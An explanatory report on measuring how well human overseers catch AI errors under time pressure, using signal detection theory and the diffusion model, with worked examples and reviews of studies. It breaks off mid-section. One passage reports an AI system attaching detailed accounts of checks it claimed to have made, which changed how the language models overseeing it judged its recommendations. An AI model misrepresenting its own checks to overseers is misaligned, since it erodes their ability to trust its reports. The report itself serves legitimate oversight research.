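# Signal detection and diffusion models of human oversight under time pressure

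## What a human overseer decides and why time matters

The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight of AI as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Oversight can mean a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, or a developer tracking a system's error rate over several weeks and then retraining the system.

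*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an overseer can reduce harm. The overseer can take over when the system reaches the limits of its competence, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Signal detection theory and the diffusion model, two tools from experimental psychology, apply most directly to detecting errors, which involves noticing that an output is inadequate and deciding whether to override it.

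### Four possible outcomes

In its simplest form, error detection requires a human overseer to accept or reject an AI system's output, such as a diagnosis, a draft letter or a block of code. An output is *flawed* if the overseer should reject it and *sound* if the overseer should accept it, according to a known correct answer. The overseer can accept or reject either kind of output, so there are four possible outcomes.

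| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed output** | Hit | Miss |
| **Sound output** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The signal here is a flaw, so catching one counts as a hit. Textbooks on signal detection call the bottom right cell a "correct rejection" because the observer has correctly rejected the presence of a signal. That name would be confusing for overseers, who accept the output in that cell. Some studies of oversight also reverse the convention and count accepting a sound output as a hit, so it is worth checking which convention each study uses before comparing numbers.

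Only two of the table's four cells are independent. An overseer who catches 80% of the flawed outputs must miss the other 20%, and the share of sound outputs they wrongly flag likewise determines the share they accept. We therefore need both the hit rate and the false alarm rate to describe the whole table, and those two are enough.

A plain accuracy score merges the two rows into one number, which is misleading when flaws are rare. Suppose 95 of 100 outputs are sound. A person who accepts everything without looking scores 95% but catches none of the five flawed outputs. A careful colleague who rejects four of the flawed outputs, and wrongly rejects ten of the sound ones, scores lower, at 89%.

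The opposite mistake is to test people only on flawed outputs. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which someone studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" every time. That perfect score could come from a person with an excellent memory or from an amnesic who says yes to everything. An overseer who rejects every output would also pass a test that contained only flawed ones. A fair test needs both kinds of item, and Wixted remarks that researchers still forget this surprisingly often.

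In live work, nobody knows in advance which outputs are flawed, and there may be very few flawed ones. To measure how many flaws an overseer catches, organisations can place known flaws, called *seeded errors*, among the ordinary outputs.

### Sensitivity, response bias and caution

Ana is a software engineer who reviews changes to her company's payment software. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs largely on its own, proposes the changes, and each one goes live if she approves it. Occasionally a change contains a mistake, such as a bug that pays a refund twice.

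*Sensitivity* (d′) is how far apart flawed and sound changes look to Ana. She easily spots the double refund if she knows the payment code well, but flawed and sound changes look much alike to her if the agent has written in a programming language she barely reads. Sensitivity depends on both the reviewer and the material, so it falls when the bug is subtler or the reviewer knows less.

*Response bias* (the criterion, c) is how much evidence of a flaw Ana needs before she rejects a change. If every rejection requires a written justification and makes a colleague wait another day, she will approve changes that make her vaguely uneasy. In the week after a bad change has taken the website down, she may reject changes on the slightest suspicion. Her ability to detect flaws can be the same in both cases. The task itself doesn't determine a correct criterion. Wixted explains that people set it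 for themselves, though instructions and incentives can move it.

*Caution* (boundary separation, a) is how much evidence Ana gathers before she gives either answer. On a quiet morning she reads the whole change and runs the tests. With forty more in the queue, she skims the first screen and decides. Caution is different from response bias, though the two are easy to confuse because hurried reviewers often lean toward approval. A reviewer can decide quickly without favoring either answer, or take a long time and still favor approval.

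Sensitivity and response bias come from signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s. It combines statistics with the study of perception to measure how well an observer tells two states of the world apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker have since proposed it as a framework for human oversight. Caution comes from the diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 to explain how people retrieve memories. In this model, a person making a judgment accumulates evidence until there is enough for one answer or the other.

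The diffusion model adds a few more quantities. The *drift rate* (v) is how fast, on average, evidence for the right answer builds up while Ana looks. The *starting point* (z) is where the build-up begins. After twenty good changes in a row, she may open the next one already leaning toward accepting it. *Non-decision time* is the part of her response time she doesn't spend weighing evidence, such as waiting for the page to load and clicking the button.

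These distinctions matter because a drop in performance can have several causes, each with its own remedy. Suppose Ana's company doubles the number of changes that she and her colleague Ben must review in a day. It tests each of them on 50 flawed and 50 sound changes, both before and after the new quota. Before the quota, each rejects 40 of the flawed changes and 10 of the sound ones. Afterwards, each rejects only 25 of the flawed changes, so the quota has hurt them equally if we measure only detection rate.

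Ana and Ben differ in their false alarms. Ana now rejects only 2 of the sound changes, while Ben still rejects 10. Ana has become reluctant to reject anything, but she distinguishes flawed from sound changes about as well as she did before. The company could probably recover many of her hits by making rejections less burdensome for her, though she would also raise some extra false alarms. Ben raises as many false alarms as before and finds fewer flaws, so his sensitivity has fallen.

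It helps to know how long Ben takes on each change. If he answers in half the time he used to, he is probably stopping before he has seen enough, and a lighter quota should help. If he stays late and spends as long on each change as before, he is getting less out of each minute, perhaps because he is tired, and rest may help him more than extra minutes. The reason for adding a second model is that it uses response times, which can in principle distinguish these two explanations when a table of hits and false alarms cannot.

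*Time pressure* is any limit, instruction or incentive that makes people answer sooner than they would choose to. How much it reduces their sensitivity depends on where they are on the *speed-accuracy curve*, which plots sensitivity against the time allowed. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. With a fifth of a second to look, they were right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With two seconds they were right nearly 90% of the time, and removing the limit made little further difference. These figures measure accuracy rather than sensitivity, but they show the typical shape, a steep rise that then flattens. For a long legal file or a large code change, the curve may flatten only after many minutes.

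### How long people get in practice

*Judgment time* is the time from when an output appears to when the overseer answers. Workplaces seldom publish it, but they do publish caseloads and processing targets, which can be used to calculate an upper limit.

One of the better documented cases comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where staff attorneys check requests for default judgment, a ruling that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded. The court sends as many as 30,000 such requests in debt collection cases to manual review each year. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate from weekly caseloads and available attorney hours that the average review takes four minutes. In that time the attorney has to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages about 55 pages,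 which leaves a little over four seconds a page, too little to read the whole file. Law students the researchers trained to apply a detailed checklist needed 14.1 minutes per case.

The attorneys were checking creditors' paperwork, not AI output, but the decision has the same form. Worledge and colleagues later tested an AI assistant for this task in an experiment with law students. They also audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. About 4% had defects that should have ruled out a judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum awarded, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before judgment. Three people annotated each case independently, and the researchers took the majority view as the right answer.

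Of those 188 cases, 96 had entered the sample only because a plaintiff had requested a judgment, and the court had granted every one. The court behaved much like the person who accepts everything. If only the gravest defects count, it was right in 96% of the audited cases but stopped none of the bad ones. We cannot tell from the audit whether the four minutes were to blame. The attorneys may have missed the defects for lack of time, or noticed some and let them pass. Because the sample contains no rejections, we cannot separate poor detection from a strong bias towards accepting.

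Passport checks are timed in seconds. Hua and colleagues mention reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. The Philippine Bureau of Immigration aims to process 99% of travellers within 45 seconds at primary inspection, according to the local news outlet OpinYon. Officers may work faster in practice. A bureau official quoted in Inquirer News' *BI* (2019) said that a single officer typically handles 400 to 700 passengers in two to three hours, or roughly 10 to 27 seconds each.

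Besides the officer's judgment, the 45-second target covers scanning the document, typing in data and sending it off for a records check, most of which is non-decision time. Hua and colleagues report that people under no time pressure typically take 5 to 6 seconds to decide whether a face matches a photograph. Error rates for unfamiliar faces are around 20% to 30%, even in favourable laboratory conditions. A 45-second target could leave ample time for the comparison or almost none, depending on how much typing there is. Where a facial recognition system makes the first comparison, the officer decides whether to endorse or overturn its result.

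Content moderation is a clearer case of AI oversight. After an automated system flags a post or video as potentially harmful, a human moderator must assess it "within seconds", according to the EDPS, citing Gillespie (2020).

Pressure can also arise without a fixed time limit for each item. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* points out that passport officers can see the queue in front of them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer system matched tax records against welfare recipients' declared income and generated debt notices that staff were supposed to validate. Staff had the formal power to stop a wrong notice, but the EDPS recounts that many passed notices on without a proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

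### The legal duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under *Article 14* (European Commission online edition), providers must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to understand its limits, stay aware of *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output), disregard or reverse its output, and halt it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive that rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

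These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. Short judgment times limit knowledge the most. An overseer with a working "reject" button and thirty seconds for a fifty-page file has the power and may well have the best intentions, but the button helps little because they cannot read enough to tell whether to press it.

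Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review. It requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The EDPS advises organisations to give reviewers enough time and notes that the amount depends on the decision. In its example, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. The EDPS gives no figure either, so each organisation has to find out how long its overseers need.

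## Scoring accept and reject decisions with signal detection theory

An organisation can measure how a time limit affects its reviewers' decisions by giving them a mix of flawed and sound outputs, once with the limit and once without. It can then calculate d′ and c in a spreadsheet from the hit rate and false alarm rate in each condition. Deciding what should count as a hit is harder, and studies of AI advice define it differently even though they use the same terms.

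### Two bell curves and a cut-off

Suppose a reviewer checks letters that an AI system drafts to the members of a pension fund. Signal detection theory treats how suspicious each letter looks to her as a single number. Sound letters look less suspicious than flawed ones on average, but a sound letter may contain an odd-looking figure that is correct, and a letter with the wrong payment date may read smoothly. The simplest version of the theory assumes that her suspicion of sound letters follows a bell curve, and that her suspicion of flawed letters follows a second bell curve with the same width but a higher average, which overlaps the first.

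Signal detection theory can also apply when the evidence is in plain view, such as a letter on a screen. The classic experiments used faint tones and dim lights, where noise in the senses blurs the evidence, but uncertainty can also arise because two categories overlap. O'Brien and Feldman illustrate this with height in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*. If someone tells you that a person is 5 feet 6 inches tall, you understand the number perfectly, but you can't be sure whether the person is a man or a woman, because the two groups overlap. The paper also cites several experiments in which people sorted numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves and performed much as the theory predicts.

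The reviewer needs a cut-off, a level of suspicion above which she rejects. The share of the flawed curve beyond the cut-off is her hit rate, H, and the share of the sound curve beyond it is her false alarm rate, F. Moving the cut-off to the right lowers both rates. Wixted stresses that mistakes in this model come from misleading perceptions rather than guesses, as when a flawed letter looks fine to her.

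We can't see the curves, but we can work out how far apart they are. The function z turns a share into a distance in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. (Excel calls this function NORM.S.INV, and the statistics language R calls it qnorm.) If the reviewer rejects 20% of sound letters, her cut-off must lie 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of the sound curve. If she rejects 80% of flawed letters, it must lie 0.84 below the centre of the flawed curve. The two centres are therefore 1.68 standard deviations apart, and that distance is d′:

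d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the distance from the point halfway between the two centres to the cut-off:

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

This reviewer's cut-off is at the halfway point, so her c is 0. A positive c would put the cut-off further to the right, so she would need more sign of a flaw before rejecting a letter. A d′ of 0 would mean that flawed and sound letters look the same to her.

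### Two ways to lose five points of accuracy

Clara and David both review these letters. In a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound letters and no time limit, each rejects 80 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones. The fund then repeats the test with new letters and a time limit.

| | Flawed letters rejected | Sound letters rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer, no limit | 80 | 20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
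| Clara, time limit | 60 | 10 | 75% | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| David, time limit | 75 | 25 | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |

In the accuracy column, the limit looks equally harmful to both. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate, a popular alternative to d′, is also the same for both, at 50 points, because with equal numbers of flawed and sound letters it is accuracy on another scale.

Clara has mainly become more reluctant to reject. If she kept her hurried d′ of 1.53 but moved her cut-off back to the halfway point, she would reject 78 flawed letters and 22 sound ones, and her accuracy would be 78%. So about three of the five percentage points she lost come from bias and two from lower sensitivity. All of David's loss comes from lower sensitivity, and moving his cut-off in either direction would lower his accuracy further. Clara and David therefore need different remedies, as Ana and Ben did, although how freely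 Clara should reject also depends on how common flaws are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

With only 100 letters of each kind, the standard error of each d′ is about 0.2, so both drops in sensitivity could be due to chance. Clara's change in c is large enough that it probably isn't.

Accuracy can also differ when sensitivity doesn't. In Wixted's example of a memory test for faces, one person scores 84% and another 74%. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, while the second has rates of 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, so their memory is equally good, and the second person scores lower because they say yes too readily.

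A reviewer's c can change even when their cut-off stays in the same place relative to the sound curve, because c is measured from the halfway point between the sound and flawed curves. Ben's hit rate, for example, fell from 80% to 50% while his false alarm rate stayed at 20%, so his d′ fell from 1.68 to 0.84 and his c rose from 0 to +0.42. He was just as ready as before to reject a sound change, but the flawed curve had moved closer to the sound curve, which shifted the halfway point. When d′ and c change together, it's worth checking the false alarm rate before concluding that a reviewer has become more lenient.

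### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas fail when a reviewer catches every flaw or never raises a false alarm, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens often in oversight studies because they may contain few seeded errors.

One standard remedy, the *log-linear correction*, adds half a response to each count and one to each total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (flawed outputs + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (sound outputs + 1)

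*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction to measure how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones. Wixted describes another, which changes only the extreme rates. A perfect hit rate on N flawed outputs becomes 1 − 0.5/N, and a false alarm rate of 0 becomes 0.5/N. For someone who catches all 25 of 25 flaws, both methods give a hit rate of about 0.98. The log-linear version also moves everyone else's scores slightly towards the middle, so Clara's untimed d′ would be 1.66 rather than 1.68.

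With the log-linear correction, the highest d′ that anyone can reach depends on the length of the test. A perfect reviewer scores 2.77 on five flawed and five sound outputs, and 5.16 on a hundred of each, so the higher score is not evidence that the second reviewer is better at detecting flaws. Wixted argues that when many people score at the extremes, the procedure is at fault, perhaps because the task is too easy or the test too short, and that researchers should fix it rather than switch to another measure.

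When the hit rate is near 100%, estimates of d′ and c can depend heavily on a few answers, as a study of AI overseers shows. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations from another AI system. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of the checks that the system claimed to have made. Compared with bare recommendations, these accounts raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60% and lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%. Because c fell from −0.94 to −1.59 while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66, the researchers attribute the whole loss of accuracy to the criterion.

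The models clearly became more inclined to reject recommendations. It is less certain that they maintained their sensitivity, because that result depends on about four answers. The models missed 1.4% of the flawed recommendations without the accounts and none with them, out of roughly 285 in each condition. After the log-linear correction, those four extra hits add nearly 0.8 to d′. If the models had still missed 1.4% with the accounts, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9.

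### What confidence ratings add

Accept or reject decisions give one hit rate and one false alarm rate, at a single cut-off. If reviewers instead rate each output from 1 ("certainly sound") to 6 ("certainly flawed"), the analyst can calculate both rates at five cut-offs. The highest cut-off rejects only outputs rated 6, the next rejects those rated 5 or 6, and so on.

Here is what Clara's untimed ratings might look like. Rejecting everything rated 4 or above reproduces her original decisions.

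| Reject outputs rated | Flawed letters rejected | Sound letters rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 | 2 | 1.93 |
| 5 or 6 | 65 | 8 | 1.79 |
| 4 to 6 | 80 | 20 | 1.68 |
| 3 to 6 | 91 | 40 | 1.59 |
| 2 to 6 | 97 | 70 | 1.36 |

Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for each row gives a *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve. A reviewer who can't tell flawed letters from sound ones produces a straight diagonal, and a better reviewer produces a curve that bows towards the top left corner. The area under the curve summarises sensitivity across all the cut-offs. Clara's area is about 0.87, compared with 0.50 for guessing. This means that if we pick one flawed and one sound letter at random, there is about an 87% chance that Clara gave the flawed one the higher rating, counting ties as half. Wixted recommends the area for applied work because, unlike d′, it doesn't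 depend on the curves for flawed and sound letters being bell-shaped and equally wide.

We can also use the ratings to test that assumption. If the curves were equally wide, d′ would be the same in every row, apart from chance. Clara's d′ drops steadily from 1.93 to 1.36 as the cut-off becomes more lenient, and O'Brien and Feldman explain that such a change indicates unequal widths. The usual check is to plot z(H) against z(F), which gives a straight line with a slope of 1 if the widths are equal. Clara's slope is about 0.8, so suspicion varies more among her flawed letters than among her sound ones. This is plausible because some real errors will be glaring and others almost invisible.

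Under the time limit, she wrongly rejected 10% of sound letters and caught 60% of the flawed ones. If the limit had only shifted her cut-off to that false alarm rate, she would have caught 66% of the flawed letters, assuming equal widths and her old d′ of 1.68. The ROC curve from her actual ratings, which allows for unequal widths, gives 69%. Without ratings, we would have seen only the 6-point shortfall that corresponds to the fall in d′ from 1.68 to 1.53. The shortfall from the ROC curve is 9 points, so the limit may have hurt her sensitivity more than we first thought.

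A reviewer's confidence ratings help only if they vary with the strength of the evidence. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one model's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

Another way to avoid the criterion is to show two outputs side by side and ask which one contains the flaw. Wixted points out that percent correct is then a good measure, because the person picks whichever output looks worse. This test suits a laboratory comparison of two interfaces, but most overseers have to judge one output at a time, and the test would not measure their reluctance to reject.

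### What counts as the signal

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that human oversight reduces risk only if people reliably detect the system's errors, and they propose using signal detection theory to study this. They treat an error in the output as the signal and group the influences on sensitivity and response bias into features of the task, the system and the person. A time limit would be a feature of the task, and the framework can be used to study whether it changes sensitivity or response bias.

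Other studies of AI advice use the same formulas with a different signal. For example, a doctor might decide whether a scan shows a tumour after seeing an AI system's verdict.

| Signal | A hit is | What d′ measures |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | Answering "tumour" when there is one | How good the final answers are |
| The AI being wrong | Rejecting a wrong verdict | How well the doctor catches the AI's errors |
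| The AI being right | Adopting a correct verdict | How well the doctor tells good advice from bad |

The choice of signal can change the conclusion. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of the scans with tumours and 70% of those without. One doctor copies every verdict. Another ignores the AI and is also right 70% of the time on each kind of scan, but her errors are independent of the AI's. If the tumour is the signal, both doctors have a d′ of 1.05. If the AI's error is the signal, the independent doctor still has a d′ of 1.05, because she disagrees with 70% of the wrong verdicts and 30% of the right ones. The copying doctor never disagrees and has a d′ of 0. The first calculation therefore doesn't show whether the doctors are catching the AI's errors.

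Scoring against the state of the world can still show whether a person and a system do better together than apart. O'Brien and Feldman had people judge from four numerical gauges whether a machine was failing, with advice from an automated expert. They varied the expert's d′ from 0.19 to 2.77, while the gauges had a combined d′ of 1.30. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the expert was always better than the gauges, so nobody could tell whether people had combined the two sources or just followed the expert.

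In signal detection theory, a person who makes perfect use of two independent sources should reach a d′ equal to the square root of the sum of the sources' squared d′ values. Gauges with a d′ of 1.30 and an expert with a d′ of 0.93 should together give 1.60. People performed better as the expert improved, and the pattern of improvement ruled out their using only the gauges or only the expert throughout. The data did not show whether they combined the sources or switched to whichever was better.

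Either the AI's errors or its correct outputs can be treated as the signal. For the same decisions, d′ is the same either way, but c changes sign because rejecting less means accepting more. This can confuse comparisons between papers, since a positive c can mean a lean towards accepting the AI's output in one paper and towards rejecting it in another.

### Errors without an agreed right answer

All of these scores require someone to know which outputs are flawed. A wrong diagnosis or payment date may take work to identify, but there is a correct answer to check it against. Unfairness is harder to identify. Langer and colleagues include it among the errors that overseers should detect, and they note that the analyst has to choose a standard of fairness before calling any output unfair.

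There may be no standard that everyone accepts for judging a single case. Merritt (2026), in *A missed opportunity*, notes that people often disagree about whether a given incident reflects prejudice. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, add that we often lack the necessary comparison. If we see a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant, we may not know how he treats everyone else. An overseer who sees one rejected loan application has much the same problem, because discrimination may be visible only as a difference between groups.

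Jakob and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the standard in advance. In their experiments on pay raises, participants first learn a rule for deciding from three performance scores whether an employee deserves a raise. They then see each employee's name, portrait and scores, along with the decision of a panel of supervisors, and flag decisions that might be biased. A decision that breaks the rule counts as a signal, whether the panel refused a deserved raise or granted an undeserved one. Every case therefore has a correct answer, and the researchers can present many cases with and without a signal.

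The method measures how well people detect departures from the rule, which isn't quite the same as detecting discrimination, because a decision can break the rule for reasons unrelated to gender. A reviewer who thinks the rule is unfair, and flags decisions on that basis, would get a low d′ for disagreeing with the researchers. But an organisation that wants to test its overseers on fairness has to write down such a rule, and people can then argue about it openly.

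Across these studies, people saw more discrimination when a decision did harm, as when the panel refused a raise, and when it matched their expectations about who suffers discrimination. Harm had a small effect on sensitivity and a large effect on response bias. The same person may therefore use different cut-offs for refusals and approvals, and a single c for all decisions would hide the difference. In a test of overseers for a lending system, it would make sense to score rejected and approved applications separately.

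### When the AI contradicts the reviewer

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) treated correct advice as the signal. They reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. In cases where the person's own judgment differed from the AI's, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong.

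The 80% sounds like good oversight, but people also rejected 66% of the correct advice. Translated into this report's terms, with wrong advice as the flawed output, H is 0.80 and F is 0.66:

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.66) = 0.84 − 0.41 = 0.43

c = −0.5 × (0.84 + 0.41) = −0.63

People were poor at telling good advice from bad and leaned strongly towards rejecting both. In Berger and colleagues' own scoring, which counts adopting correct advice as a hit, the bias is +0.63. These results are calculated from average rates across very different tasks, so they describe the overall pattern and may not fit any one dataset.

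Disputes in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and disputes in which it was wrong made up 13%. At the rates above, people reached the right answer in about 52% of disputes. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have been right in 62%.

Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which the person and the AI judge separately, and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. The tie-break arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. They attribute the difference partly to people's inability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and partly to their reluctance to take advice at all. The average rates suggest it was mainly the reluctance. The tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.48,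 barely above the 0.43 of people who received advice. But their c was +0.31 instead of −0.63, meaning they sided with the AI more often, and this made them more accurate because the AI was usually right.

These figures cover only disputes, so an organisation that wants to know how many AI errors get past its reviewers must also count the cases in which the reviewer made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, but people initially disagreed with a wrong answer in only 13% of all cases. If we assume, as Berger and colleagues do, that people who agree with the AI stick to their answer, they rejected about 45% of all its wrong answers and 18% of all its right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about +0.5. When all cases are counted, the same people appear to lean towards accepting the AI's answers, and more than half of its errors get through.

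Both calculations are valid. The first describes what people do once they disagree with the AI, and the second describes how well the whole arrangement works as a safeguard. A paper that reports only one could easily mislead a reader who needs the other. In six of the ten datasets, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Having committed to an answer, they may have been more stubborn than an overseer whose first view of a case is the AI's finished output.

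### Recommendations and the criterion

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) scored people's judgments against the state of the world, in this case whether a particular theme was present in each set of 16 words. The 290 online participants each used one of five interfaces. One offered no AI help. Three gave an AI recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth let people explore the evidence without a recommendation. GPT-4 generated the AI material in advance, and the researchers calibrated it to be right 70% of the time.

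Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the interfaces, but the criterion, c, did. A lower c means that people needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Compared with people who had no AI help, c was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, and by 0.21 with a recommendation and exploration tools. Exploration tools without a recommendation did not change c significantly. Knowledge of this kind of puzzle was associated with higher sensitivity but made no difference to the criterion, so Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices.

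The shift, which they call a "hidden bias", did not show up in overall accuracy. It is less clear whether it did any harm. The baseline criterion in their statistical model was +1.16, a strong reluctance to say "present", so lowering it by 0.2 or 0.3 moves people closer to the neutral point. The scores also combine trials on which the AI was right with trials on which it was wrong, so we can't tell from them whether anyone was worse at catching its mistakes.

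The short test also limits the conclusions. Each person did ten trials with feedback and then ten without. If half of the ten had a theme, a person's hit rate can take only six values. With the log-linear correction, changing one answer moves that person's c by between 0.21 and 0.35, about as much as the differences between interfaces, and moves d′ by twice that. Ten trials therefore provide very little information about any individual. Averages over the roughly 58 people who used each interface are much more precise, with a standard error of 0.06 for the differences in c.

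Changes in bias are easier to detect from those averages than changes in sensitivity. The criterion is half the sum of two z scores and d′ is the full difference between them, so sampling error in d′ is twice as large. A standard error of 0.06 for c suggests one of at least 0.12 for d′, so a difference in sensitivity would need to be about 0.24 to be significant. The experiment would probably have detected a loss like David's, from 1.68 to 1.35, but probably not one like Clara's, from 1.68 to 1.53. It therefore gives reasonable evidence that recommendations shifted the criterion, but only weak evidence that they didn't change sensitivity.

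A baseline of +1.16 is also close to the maximum score. With the log-linear correction, someone who never said "present" in ten trials would score +1.38, the highest value possible on such a short test. If people without AI help really averaged close to +1.16, many of them must have had no false alarms, and their scores would depend heavily on the choice of correction. A longer test, or puzzles in which people say "present" more often, would avoid this problem.

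Benk and Miller found a much larger difference in speed. People who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision on average, while those who explored the evidence without one took 48.5 seconds. We can't tell from d′ and c whether the recommendation led people to stop looking sooner, or whether they weighed the words for just as long and the other group spent the extra 20 seconds operating the exploration tools.

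## How the diffusion model separates caution from sensitivity

The diffusion model can help explain differences in speed like the one Benk and Miller found, because it predicts both which answer people give and how long they take.

### One judgment, step by step

Elena checks captions that an AI system writes for a newspaper's photographs. She accepts captions that match their pictures and rejects the rest. The next caption describes firefighters carrying a child out of a flooded house.

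In the diffusion model, Elena's evidence is a single number that rises when a detail supports the caption and falls when a detail counts against it. She accepts the caption if the number reaches an upper boundary, a, and rejects it if the number falls to 0. Suppose a is 6 and she starts halfway, at z = 3. The helmets look right, and her evidence rises to 4. One badge looks more like a police badge, and her evidence drops to 2.5. Then she notices a fire engine in the background, and after a few more rises and falls her evidence reaches 6. All this takes 5.8 seconds. Loading the picture and clicking "accept" take another 1.5 seconds, which is her non-decision time, so her judgment time is 7.3 seconds.

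Over each tiny slice of time dt, her evidence x changes by

dx = v dt + dW, starting from x = z

The first part, v dt, is the drift, which pushes the evidence up if the caption is sound and down if it is flawed. The second part, dW, is random noise with mean zero and variance dt. Because of the noise, Elena takes longer over some captions than over others that are just as clear, and she sometimes reaches the wrong boundary.

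If v is 0.4, one second of looking adds 0.4 to Elena's evidence on average, but the noise over that second has a standard deviation of 1, so she learns little from a quick glance. The total drift grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with the square root of time. If there were no boundaries, 16 seconds of looking would add 6.4 on average, with a noise standard deviation of 4. So Elena becomes more accurate by looking longer, but each extra second helps less than the one before.

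*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) traces the diffusion model back to the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure from the 1940s. A statistician using this test takes one observation at a time and stops once the odds in favour of one hypothesis pass a set level. For a given error rate, no other procedure needs fewer observations on average. The diffusion model is the continuous version of this test, so anyone who decided exactly as it describes would be as fast as possible for their level of accuracy.

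A boundary of 6 is large by laboratory standards. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) gives a typical range of 0.5 to 2. Elena's judgment is like a laboratory decision slowed down tenfold. If we measured time in units of ten seconds instead of one, her boundary would be 1.9 and her drift rate 1.26, both ordinary values.

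Slow judgments may not work like fast ones. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, recommend the diffusion model only for single-stage decisions with average response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, suggest that people who take much longer have probably made several attempts at the decision, perhaps with different information each time.

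The standard model also assumes that drift stays constant throughout a judgment, which is doubtful when evidence arrives unevenly. In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 publications on decisions in traffic, where the evidence changes as a car approaches. Nearly all of those publications let drift vary within a decision. Evidence can also arrive unevenly for someone reading a long report, who may see nothing wrong until she reaches the one flawed paragraph. Elena's task suits the standard model better because the whole picture is in front of her from the start.

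### Less caution or weaker evidence

If Elena starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise is 1, two formulas give her accuracy and her average decision time. Bogacz and colleagues place the boundaries at equal distances above and below zero, so their formulas look slightly different, but they are equivalent to these:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−va))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

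Spreadsheets have both functions, and tanh simply rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows.

Suppose the newspaper tests Elena on equal numbers of flawed and sound captions. With a drift rate of 0.4 and a boundary of 6, she gets 91.7% right and takes 6.3 seconds on average to decide. Her accuracy could drop to 76.9% in two ways.

| | Drift rate (v) | Caution (a) | Correct | Mean decision time | d′ |
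|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 0.4 | 6 | 91.7% | 6.3 s | 2.77 |
| Half the caution | 0.4 | 3 | 76.9% | 2.0 s | 1.47 |
| Half the drift rate | 0.2 | 6 | 76.9% | 8.1 s | 1.47 |

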